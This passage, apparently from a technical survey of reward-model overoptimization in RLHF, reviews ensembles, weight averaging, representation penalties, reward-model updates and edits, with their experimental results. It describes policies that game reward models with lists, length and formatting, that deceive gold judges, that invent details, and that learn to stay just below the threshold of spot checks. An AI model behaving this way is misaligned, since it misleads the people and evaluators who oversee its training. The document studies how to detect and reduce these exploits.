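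The references also come from models that are mostly stronger than the policies, so the policies might improve just by learning from better answers. Dou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three of the policies directly on the references. InternLM3-8B stayed at about 56.4 and Qwen2.5-7B at 54.7, while Qwen2.5-32B rose to 65.8. All three did much better when trained against POLAR-7B, so imitation doesn't explain the gains.

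Simple similarity to a good answer is harder to rule out as an explanation for POLAR's benefit under PPO. On the preference tests, an OpenAI embedding model that only measures how similar each response is to the reference chose correctly 65.5% of the time. POLAR-1.8B scored 66.3% after pretraining, before any training on human rankings. On these tests, then, pretraining alone added little beyond ordinary text similarity. Training a policy with embedding similarity as the reward would show how much of POLAR's benefit under PPO comes from similarity to the reference.

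Compute is the largest remaining confound. Pretraining POLAR-7B took 912 GPUs about 175 hours, or roughly 160,000 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning on human rankings took about 8 GPU-hours. The ablated models skipped this pretraining stage, so they had processed trillions fewer tokens. A useful control would be to continue ordinary next-word training on the same text. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from a stronger base model rather than from learning to tell policies apart. The comparison between POLAR's two sizes has a similar problem, because the larger model also had nearly four times as much pretraining data.

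Dou and colleagues found that POLAR's validation loss is proportional to N^(−0.0425), where N is the number of parameters, so ten times as many parameters would reduce the loss by about 9%. But this loss measures how well the model tells policies apart, and a lower value doesn't guarantee a reward model that is harder to exploit.

### Gold reward curves for pretrained and generative judges

GRAM, a generative reward model by Wang and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. In its pretraining stage, a language model learns to write two different responses to each prompt, without being told which is better. It then learns from human comparisons to pick the better of two responses.

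Wang and colleagues used GRAM and several baselines to select among up to 244 responses from Llama-3.1-8B, a KL of 4.5. A separate reward model, trained on AlpacaFarm preferences, served as the gold reward. With the baselines, the gold reward began to fall beyond a KL of about 3, or roughly 54 responses. GRAM reduced this decline. The baselines included other generative reward models, so the generative format alone doesn't explain the difference.

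GRAM also uses label smoothing, but pretraining seems to matter more, at least for accuracy. With an 8-billion-parameter model, label smoothing alone raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.0% to 80.7%, and adding the pretraining stage raised it to 85.1%. The content of the pretraining data mattered too. In a test on summaries with only 5,000 labelled comparisons, accuracy was 56.5% for an ordinary reward model, 67.4% after pretraining on data without summaries, and 74.7% after pretraining on summaries alone.

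This is the best evidence here that a pretraining stage can delay overoptimization, but it covers only mild optimization pressure. Some of the baselines' decline may also come from differences between the AlpacaFarm preferences and the baselines' training data.

Work from 2026 shows that generative reward models can still be exploited. In story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, one policy was trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before answering. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Judges that reasoned were more accurate on held-out stories, but judges that gave only a verdict produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Among reasoning judges, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

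Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. After fine-tuning, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed much less in how well they agreed with the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. But policies trained with GRPO against the non-reasoning judges overoptimized, while those trained against the reasoning judges reached very high gold scores.

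Liu and colleagues trained their judges to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning, which turned out to be essential, while Raychev and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts. Liu and colleagues also used a gold judge that reasons, while Raychev and colleagues used one that gives only a verdict. In both projects, the judges that worked like the gold judge did better, so part of each result may reflect this similarity rather than better judgment. When Raychev and colleagues had another language model compare 80 pairs of stories, the verdict-only judges' advantage shrank to 42 wins against 38.

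The high gold scores in the experiments by Liu and colleagues were also misleading, because the policies had learned to write responses that deceived the gold judge. The same strategy worked on other judges, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy used it to win about 90% of its creative writing comparisons on Arena-Hard. A gold reward that keeps rising can therefore mean the policy is exploiting the gold judge too. Arena-Hard is also one of the benchmarks on which POLAR-7B improved Llama most, from 42.3 to 62.0. Llama's smaller gain on mathematics, from 67.6 to 72.2, is more reliable evidence of improvement, because a policy can't get a wrong answer marked correct by persuading a judge.

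## Do ensembles help, and what happens when all members make the same mistake?

A response that exploits a mistake in one reward model may not get a high score from another. Developers can therefore train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, ensembles usually raised peak measured quality and often delayed the fall after it. They generally helped more when their members came from separate pretraining runs and so had different representations. But reward models trained on the same comparisons learn some of the same mistakes, and combining their scores can't remove those.

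### Why disagreement can flag a bad score

The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same comparisons but start from different random seeds. They score responses like those in the training data similarly because the comparisons constrain those scores. Their scores for unfamiliar responses depend more on accidents of training, such as the order of the examples. Wide disagreement is therefore a sign that the training data doesn't determine how good a response is.

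Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning several scores into one:

mean: the average of the members' scores

worst case: the lowest of the members' scores

variance penalty: mean − λ × variance

The mean doesn't account for differences between the members' scores, so one very high score can be enough to select a bad response. The worst-case rule is safe as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. The variance penalty lowers a response's score when the members score it differently, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

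Suppose three reward models score three responses, and λ is 0.5.

| Response | Gold reward | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic answer | −1 | 9, 1, 2 | **4** | 1 | −2.33 |
| Good answer | 3.5 | 2.5, 4, 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | **3.25** |
| Adequate answer | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | **3** | 3 |

Each rule selects a different response. The mean selects the off-topic answer because one member gave it a 9. The worst-case rule avoids that mistake but selects the merely adequate answer, because one member scored the good one too low. The variance penalty selects the good answer.

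If we add a fourth response, a long list of filler with a gold reward of 0 that the members score at 5.2, 5 and 4.8, all three rules choose it. Its mean is 5, its worst case is 4.8, and its score with the variance penalty is 4.99. The members barely disagree, so their scores don't distinguish it from a very good response.

Some rules also need the members' scores to be on a common scale, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't provide. If one member scored every response to a prompt 10 points higher than the others, its score would probably never be the lowest, so it would have no effect under the worst-case rule. Taking the mean would still select the same response as it would without the 10-point difference. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addressed this problem by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair. BSR later applied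 a similar penalty to whole batches.

### Ensembles against a gold reward

Coste and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' experiment to public models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The researchers also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped, because human annotators often disagree. Each ensemble had five proxies that started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data. They differed only in the initial weights of the reward head and the order of the examples.

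For best-of-n, the researchers sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL of 8.4. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the final gold reward was about 30% higher for ensembles than for the average single proxy with clean labels, and 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold reward eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean rule, but not when it used the worst-case rule or the variance penalty. The researchers found it hard to produce overoptimization in best-of-n without label noise, so the results with clean labels are better evidence that ensembles raise the gold reward than that they delay its peak.

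Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.01 prevented it while barely reducing gold reward. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which restricted the policy enough to lower its final gold reward. The small penalty may help ensembles because it keeps the policy closer to familiar responses, where disagreement between members is a more reliable warning.

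When Coste and colleagues extended some of these runs from 3,000 steps to 10,000, the ensembles' results remained stable. This is a milder test than it sounds, because a policy with a KL penalty can settle at some distance from its starting point, after which further training adds little optimization pressure.

Under the mean rule, the variance among the members almost tripled during PPO with clean labels and rose about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. The policy was evidently exploiting some members' errors by moving toward responses they overrated. With noisy labels and the variance penalty, the variance rose by only about 20%, but this is weaker evidence of robustness because the penalty directly discourages variance.

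The PPO curves don't reliably show how far the peak moved. Coste and colleagues estimated the KL as half the average squared log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, which is accurate only for small changes. If every response had a log-ratio of 20, the true KL would be 20, but this formula would give 200.

Held-out performance again predicted robustness poorly. Among the five 44-million-parameter proxies trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimize, while some with lower losses did.

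Ensembles also added to the benefit of a larger reward model. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies and noisy labels, the variance penalty gave a higher gold reward than a single proxy on 74% of prompts under best-of-n and 63% under PPO. Adding a fourth ensemble member helped noticeably, but a fifth made little difference.

Random label flips were an easy kind of noise, as in the tests of GRM and InfoRM, because they gave the ensemble members no consistent bias to learn.

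### Different pretraining runs, different mistakes

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks. In TL;DR, the policy summarizes Reddit posts, and in Helpfulness, it continues a conversation as an assistant. In the third task, XSum/NLI, the policy summarizes news articles, and the reward model checks whether each summary follows from its article.

The researchers pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial weights and the sample of web text they were trained on. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models per size.

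On held-out data, these reward models were almost equally accurate. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each chose the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one only 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they didn't. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data determines how a reward model scores responses like those in the data but not how it scores other responses.

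Reward models from the same pretraining run also shared more of their errors. Choosing the best of 64 summaries by one reward model's score raised that score by 2.21 on average. Scores from other reward models rose 89% as much if they came from the same run, and 76% as much if they came from different runs. An ensemble built from one pretraining run will therefore tend to underestimate how inflated the winning score is.

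These percentages were nearly the same with two samples as with 64. Over this range, then, the disagreement resembles the random noise of reward model B in the earlier example, which slows the rise in quality but doesn't cause a fall. The falls appeared under PPO, which took the policy much further.

The table shows how a larger T5 reward model scored the PPO policies. Both kinds of ensemble had five members and used the mean rule. The KL penalty gets weaker from top to bottom within each group, so the policy can move further.

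| Task and reward model size | KL penalty | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 220M | 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| TL;DR, 770M | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| TL;DR, 770M | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| TL;DR, 770M | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
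| TL;DR, 3B | 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| TL;DR, 3B | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| TL;DR, 3B | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

On Helpfulness, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the policy worse with a single reward model. With an ensemble of five reward models that have different pretraining seeds, the policy keeps improving until 0.05 and then declines from a higher peak. With 770-million-parameter reward models on TL;DR, only the policy trained with this type of ensemble is still improving at the weakest penalty. The same penalty can produce different KL, but ensembles with different pretraining seeds also did better when the researchers plotted reward against KL.

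Ensembles with different pretraining seeds don't always beat ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds. With 3-billion-parameter reward models on TL;DR, the two do about equally well under PPO. In best-of-64 on the same task, the pretraining-seed ensemble still did better. The summary it chose beat one from the starting policy 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the fine-tuning-seed ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model.

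The table probably makes all the policies look better than they were, because the judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. When the researchers used PaLM 2 as the judge, which wasn't trained on that data, they found more cases where quality fell as KL increased.

Ensemble members that differ only in their fine-tuning seed share the same pretrained features, while members with different pretraining seeds have different ones. Varying the pretraining seed usually helps more, so some of the errors that policies exploit probably originate in the pretrained features, and varying only the fine-tuning seed doesn't remove them. But the five pretraining runs were about equally good, so the experiment shows that combining different representations helps and doesn't test whether a better one would. GRM and InfoRM, which change the representation of a single reward model, both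 outperformed ensembles in their developers' tests.

### Mistakes that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five weaknesses that policies could exploit even in ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. These ensembles averaged the scores of 770-million-parameter reward models.

| Task | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Write about half of its answers as lists |
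| TL;DR | Write summaries twice as long, and copy passages twice as long from the post |
| XSum/NLI | Write shorter summaries with fewer numbers |

The XSum/NLI exploits are easy to understand, since a short, vague summary contains little that the reward model could mark as a contradiction. The preference for lists is harder to explain, because lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so the comparisons showed no obvious preference for them. The ensemble members may have learned to reward something that often accompanies lists.

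Disagreement between members gives little protection against such errors. Suppose three members have learned to add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every extra hundred words. For a response with 1,000 unnecessary words, they add 9, 10 and 11 points. The worst-case rule still adds 9, and a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 subtracts only 0.33 from the mean of 10. The members disagree more as the response gets longer, but over this range their scores rise much faster than the penalty.

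Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much protection shared errors leave. If J members have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as reliable as that of

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members. When they measured the errors of four real judges, the effective number was about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1.8.

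They also proved a bound on how far the best-of-n winner's score can exceed its true quality. The bound grows with √(log n / J_eff). Four judges that count as 1.5 independent judges reach the same bound at 1,000 samples as a single judge at 100. Four independent judges would reach it only at 100 million. By this measure, an ensemble can still delay overoptimization, but by far less than the number of members suggests.

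The figure of 1.5 may be too low because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge's scores. Any noise in those scores looks like an error that all the other judges share.

They also proved that no calculation on the members' scores can reveal an error that all members share. If every member scores answers with lists two points too high, the scores are the same as accurate members would give if lists really made answers two points better. To tell the two cases apart, developers need outside evidence, such as new human labels or answers they can check.

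*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained against it approaches the best policy for the members' average reward. If the members' errors average out to zero, this is also the best policy for the gold reward, and the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of members. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many members. If the members share a bias, the policy approaches the best policy for the biased reward instead, and adding members doesn't help.

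The choice of rule seems to matter less than Coste and colleagues' results suggested. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between rules, and the mean was usually at or near the top. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. The mean selected a correct answer for 12 problems, the worst-case rule for 13 and the best single judge for 9. These counts are too small to rank the rules, especially since the small model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right.

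Work from 2025 continued to use disagreement to measure uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses uncertainty estimates from ensembles or prompts in policy optimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) warns that all members of an ensemble may make the same mistake on responses far from the training data. Its reward model uses GRM's regularization.

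### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five has to keep five reward models in memory and run all of them on every response. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) reduced the memory and computation needed by averaging the reward models' weights into a single network. They fine-tuned each member with a different data order and slightly different settings, and also tried starting from different checkpoints of the same fine-tuning run.

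WARM can average its members' weights because they share the same pretraining, which keeps the weights close enough for the average to be a good reward model too. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one. WARM therefore can't combine reward models from separate pretraining runs, the kind of diversity that usually helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

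In a simplified model, Ramé and colleagues showed how averaging weights differs from averaging scores. If each training run has probability p of learning to use a feature, the feature's influence on the score is proportional to p with score averaging but to p² with weight averaging. A feature that one run in five learns has an influence of 0.2 with score averaging and 0.04 with weight averaging. A feature that every run learns keeps its full influence with both methods.

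WARM should therefore suppress errors specific to individual runs, such as memorized labelling errors, but keep mistakes that all members share. In a test with 25% of the labels flipped, WARM reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the score ensemble did and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. But if every member relies on length, Ramé and colleagues expect WARM to rely on it too.

The researchers tested WARM on TL;DR, using a larger reward model as the gold reward. In best-of-n with up to 1,000 summaries (a KL of about 5.9), WARM did better than the best single reward models and a two-member score ensemble. They didn't try larger score ensembles because of the compute required, but WARM with only two members also did better than the two-member score ensemble.

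In reinforcement learning, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as KL increased. WARM delayed the collapse, and its best policies reached a higher gold reward at a larger KL than the best policies trained against a single reward model. This is some of the clearest evidence that changing the reward model can move the peak to a larger KL as well as raise it.

Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suggest that this is because the four extra members were less accurate.

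The best policy trained against WARM beat one trained against the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The judge was the same language model that had labelled the training data, so the comparison can't detect a policy that exploited errors in those labels.

### Penalizing unusual responses

A developer with only one reward model can look for unusual responses instead of disagreement. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's hidden state for responses that the policy typically writes. The network should make larger errors on unusual responses, so they subtract its squared error from the score:

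adjusted score = r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − h(x, y)‖²

Here h(x, y) is the hidden state at one layer of the reward model, and P(x, y) is the prediction. This penalty could reject a strange response even if every ensemble member overrates it.

The researchers used it to choose among up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which corresponds to a KL of up to about 5.2. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and also tested it on harder math (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

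| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

Adding the penalty to the reward model raises the peak and reduces the fall on all three tests. But on the two unfamiliar tests, using the penalty alone, which means choosing the most typical answer, works better than combining it with the reward model.

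Part of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer in a particular format, and typical answers followed it. In one example, the reward model gave its highest score to a wrong answer that ignored the format, and the penalty moved that answer almost to the bottom. Discarding badly formatted answers instead of applying the penalty would be a useful control.

The method also depends on the reward model's own representation. When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor to match a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's hidden states, accuracy at n = 512 on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the hidden states. The hidden states evidently contained information about unreliable scores that the reward head wasn't using. Larger predictors roughly halved the prediction error but slightly reduced accuracy, perhaps because they could also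 predict the hidden states of unusual responses.

The penalty adds about as much computation as scoring each response a second time, which is less than a five-member ensemble needs, though the main experiments didn't compare the two methods. Training the predictor requires no new preference labels. The penalty would probably miss exploits that are already common in ordinary responses, such as the lists on Helpfulness, and it could reject an unusually good answer. Yu and colleagues tested it only with best-of-n, where the policy doesn't change, so its typical responses don't change either.

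## Can a reward model stay reliable while the policy keeps changing?

In reinforcement learning, the policy changes with every update, while the reward model usually stays fixed. Some researchers therefore update the reward model during training, either by giving it the policy's hidden states or by retraining it on new comparisons. Others edit out weaknesses they have already found. Retraining has the best evidence that it prevents a collapse in gold reward. Using hidden states has produced better policies, but those experiments had no gold reward to show where quality peaked.

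### Why a fixed reward model falls behind

A good representation helps a reward model apply what it has learned to new responses, but the reward model still needs comparisons to learn which differences people care about. A policy can quickly make a rare kind of response common. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting policy's responses has an unusual style. A set of 10,000 comparisons contains 20,000 responses, so only about two have that style, and the reward model learns almost nothing about whether people like it. If the reward model overrates the style, the policy can raise its share to one in five with a KL divergence of only 1.3 from the starting policy.

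In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) observed a weakness that appeared only during training. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies against fixed reward models for 600 steps and measured how much of the growing gap between proxy and gold reward came from formatting. For a Qwen policy trained against a Qwen reward model, formatting explained none of the gap at step 100 and 35% of it at step 600. Best-of-256 selection from the starting policy showed no such effect, so testing only that policy's responses would have missed the problem.

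The Qwen and Llama reward models were equally accurate on held-out pairs, at 79.8%, but the policies trained against them behaved very differently. When asked about studies, laws or companies that don't exist, policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details at least 97% of the time. Policies trained against the Llama reward model invented details 17% and 30% of the time, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. In these runs the gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. Even so, between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold reward.

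### Giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tried to keep the reward model up to date by letting it read the policy's hidden states. The policy computes these anyway, so their method, R2M, adds little cost. It replaces the reward model's usual representation H with a mixture:

H_final = ωH + (1 − ω)Ĥ

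Ĥ is a weighted average of the policy's last-layer hidden states. A small attention module compares H with the policy's hidden state at every token and gives more weight to the states that match best. The weight ω on the ordinary representation starts at 1 and falls to a floor of 0.6 or 0.7, so that representation always counts for more than the policy's. With a floor of 0.6, ω stops falling a little before the middle of training.

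After each policy update, R2M adjusts the attention module and the reward head and keeps the rest of the reward model frozen. It uses no new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, then applies the Bradley–Terry loss. Late in training, the policy's responses become more alike and so do their scores, so a second loss term encourages scores in which a few responses stand out.

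The reward model could reinforce its own mistakes. If the top-scoring response exploits a weakness in the reward model, the update labels that response as preferred and increases its score margin over the others. Only the policy's hidden states can correct this, by changing which response scores highest.

There is some evidence that hidden states contain information about whether a response exploits the reward model. Huang and colleagues sorted responses by hand into normal and exploitative ones. The average similarity of the hidden states was 0.75 among normal responses and 0.67 among exploitative ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. InfoRM's Cluster Separation Index uses a similar separation to warn of overoptimization. However, separating the groups doesn't show which one people prefer.

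The table shows how policies trained with RLOO performed. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-adjusted win rates, and the TL;DR figures show how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Pythia-2.8B, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 15.5 | 22.9 | 42.3 |
| Ordinary, fixed | 21.9 | 28.4 | 75.3 |
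| Ordinary, with more training on preference pairs beforehand | 22.8 | 30.5 | 67.3 |
| Ordinary, with the reward head updated on its own labels | 23.2 | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| R2M without updates | 15.8 | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 24.8 | 34.5 | 81.6 |

R2M gives the best policy in every column. Updating only the reward head on its own labels helps dialogue a little but hurts summarization, so the self-made labels alone are not enough. R2M improves the policy by similar amounts with GRPO, which rescales the scores for each prompt, so a stronger training signal is unlikely to explain the whole gain. R2M also makes the Llama policy's answers shorter than the fixed reward model does, which suggests that the policy isn't just exploiting a preference for length.

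In the ablations, run on the Llama policy, replacing the hidden states with random noise reduced the win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%, below the result with an ordinary fixed reward model. Removing the Bradley–Terry loss reduced it to 31.5%, and removing the second loss term reduced it to 32.3%. The hidden states matter, but the ablations don't show that they have to come from the current policy. R2M's attention module uses a hidden state for every token, while an ordinary reward head uses only the final token's. Giving that module the starting policy's hidden states, or the reward model's own, would show whether R2M benefits from using the current policy's states or just from having one for every token.

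Huang and colleagues conclude that R2M lets the policy change more without overoptimization. However, they plotted KL only against the proxy score, and R2M's proxy changes during training. A higher score at a larger KL could therefore mean a better policy or a reward model that gives higher scores for the same quality. The final win rates suggest the policy is better, but they can't show whether quality had already peaked. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs from 72.3% to 77.4% and 78.6% in the two dialogue experiments, but the policy didn't generate the responses in those pairs.

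The R2M paper's theory doesn't settle the question either. It bounds the reward model's error by the sum of two terms, one for how far the representation is from an ideal one and one for how far the policy's responses have shifted. R2M reduces only the first term. As the policy shifts, the second term grows, so R2M's relative advantage in the bound shrinks, although the paper states that it grows.

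*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAVE, which also updates the reward model without new labels. SAVE estimates the average score for each prompt, treats responses above that average as good and those below as bad, and at first skips responses close to the average. It raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3% and the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 51.7% to 54.2%. Like R2M, it can reinforce mistakes the reward model already makes consistently.

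### Editing out known weaknesses

When developers already know about a weakness, they can try to remove it directly. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound response and a flawed one. For about two thirds of the pairs, lawyers wrote or revised a sound answer to a question about law, policy or compliance. A language model then introduced one particular flaw while keeping the length and structure almost the same. The other pairs came from an existing benchmark.

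Eight public reward models preferred the sound response in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 test pairs. Larger models were not reliably better. A 3-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 82.8%, while a 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model scored 79.9%, although the 20-billion-parameter model did beat the 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 model.

The averages also hide severe failures. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which uses GRM's text-generation loss, scored 74.2% overall and above 90% in several categories. But when the flawed answer left out necessary caveats, the model preferred the sound answer in only 15 of 70 pairs (21.4%).

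HARVE repairs the reward head without further training. For each chosen weakness, it takes the training pairs that the reward model gets wrong and averages the difference between the flawed and sound responses' hidden states. This gives one direction per weakness. The new reward head is

w_new = w − αPw

where w is the old head and Pw is the part of it that lies along those directions. At α = 1, moving along one of the directions no longer changes the score. Liu and colleagues chose a value between 1.1 and 2.5 for every model, so the edited heads actually penalize what they used to reward.

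Across the eight reward models, the edit raised average benchmark accuracy on the targeted weaknesses from 62% to 86%, while fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with general preference data reached 70%. Accuracy on the other weaknesses hardly changed. Since HARVE doesn't change the hidden states, the information needed to reject many of these flawed answers must already have been in the representation, as with Yu and colleagues' penalty for atypical responses.

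Editing GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had side effects on the hard subset of RM-Bench, raising the model's accuracy on chat from 31.8% to 64.3% but lowering it on mathematics from 36.2% to 28.9%.

All of these tests use fixed pairs, with no policy searching for high scores. HARVE edits three or four directions in a space with thousands, and a policy can still exploit the others. Reversing a preference could also create the opposite weakness, so that a reward model that used to favour answers without caveats might now favour answers with too many.

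### What happens when training continues after a repair

In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of edit, retraining a reward model on altered labels to change how much it rewarded headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. They then continued training six policies for 200 steps against each of eight edited versions and an unedited control, for a total of 54 runs.

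Before the runs, they predicted how each edit would change the policy. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from the current policy, scored them with the old and new reward models, and used the relationship

early change in f ∝ Cov(f, r_new − r_old)

Here f is any measurable property of a response, and the covariance is taken over responses to the same prompt. For example, if an edit raises the scores of responses with many headings more than those of other responses, the policy should start to write more headings. This prediction rule gave the correct direction for all 20 changes where its forecast was consistent across the six policies.

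Setting f to the gap between proxy and gold reward gives a forecast of overoptimization. For the six edits in the main analysis, the forecast had a correlation of 0.94 with the effects over steps 20 to 30. By steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77. The edits that had looked best early on tended to look worst by then, so a developer who judged them after 30 steps would have chosen badly. The reversal recurred in a replication and with GRPO.

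The policies moved furthest after edits that reduced the reward for headings and bold text, as a developer would to fix a formatting bias. In a follow-up experiment, policies again moved further after such a reduction than after an equal increase, but this time the gold reward didn't fall with distance, so the cause of the reversal remains uncertain.

Replacing the whole reward model gave more stable results. The original was trained on 3,000 comparisons and the three replacements on 20,000 or 80,000. The gold reward rose early in training with each replacement, and the replacements still ranked in the same order at step 200. Three replacements are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that broad improvements hold up better under optimization than narrow repairs.

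### Collecting fresh comparisons

Developers can also ask people to compare the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated this cycle four times. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose between them. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the results and ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They used eight random seeds for nearly every method.

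In the first round, gold reward fell below zero beyond a KL of about 200, which is far higher than best-of-n can reach. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive even at high KL when each round restarted from the original policy. Gold reward at a given KL also increased with each round, though only slightly after the third. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method.

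The best results came from training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. This makes it hard to separate the benefit of fresh data from the benefit of more data, especially since Gao and colleagues found that reward models learn almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. But the fourth round also avoided the collapse when the reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, so some of the benefit must come from using responses from a more recent policy. Training a reward model on 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy would show how much.

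Retraining the reward model doesn't necessarily fix a policy that has already overoptimized. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy instead of the original one, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of earlier policies worked better but still couldn't recover the worst runs.

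Fresh judgments can also go directly into the reward. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score on a random share of responses and added a penalty when the proxy score was much too high. They kept the expected penalty constant, so penalties were larger when checks were rarer. Checking 20% of responses instead of 2% raised the policy's win rate by about 4 percentage points, while rare checks with large penalties barely helped. In a run of about 307,000 responses, 20% is about 61,000 gold judgments, which would be expensive with human raters. Checking only suspicious responses was no more efficient per check, and policies showed early signs of learning to stay just below the threshold for suspicion.

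### Changing how the policy learns

Instead of updating the reward model, developers can steer the policy toward responses that the existing one judges well. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest that many exploits are sharp peaks, where a small change to a response causes a large jump in its score. If true quality changes smoothly, such a jump is probably a mistake. They therefore penalize steep parts of the proxy reward:

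maximize J − γ‖∇J‖²

J is the policy's average proxy score, and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights. Shifting the weights slightly along the gradient and computing the gradient again gives an estimate of the penalty's effect. This more than doubles the time for an update, but generating responses still takes far longer.

Their theory shows that sharp peaks imply a less accurate reward model, but it assumes responses that vary continuously, unlike text. The experimental evidence is more useful. In a summarization task with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, they measured a fixed reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the current policy's responses. The loss fell as the gradient became smaller, which means the reward model became more reliable on those responses.

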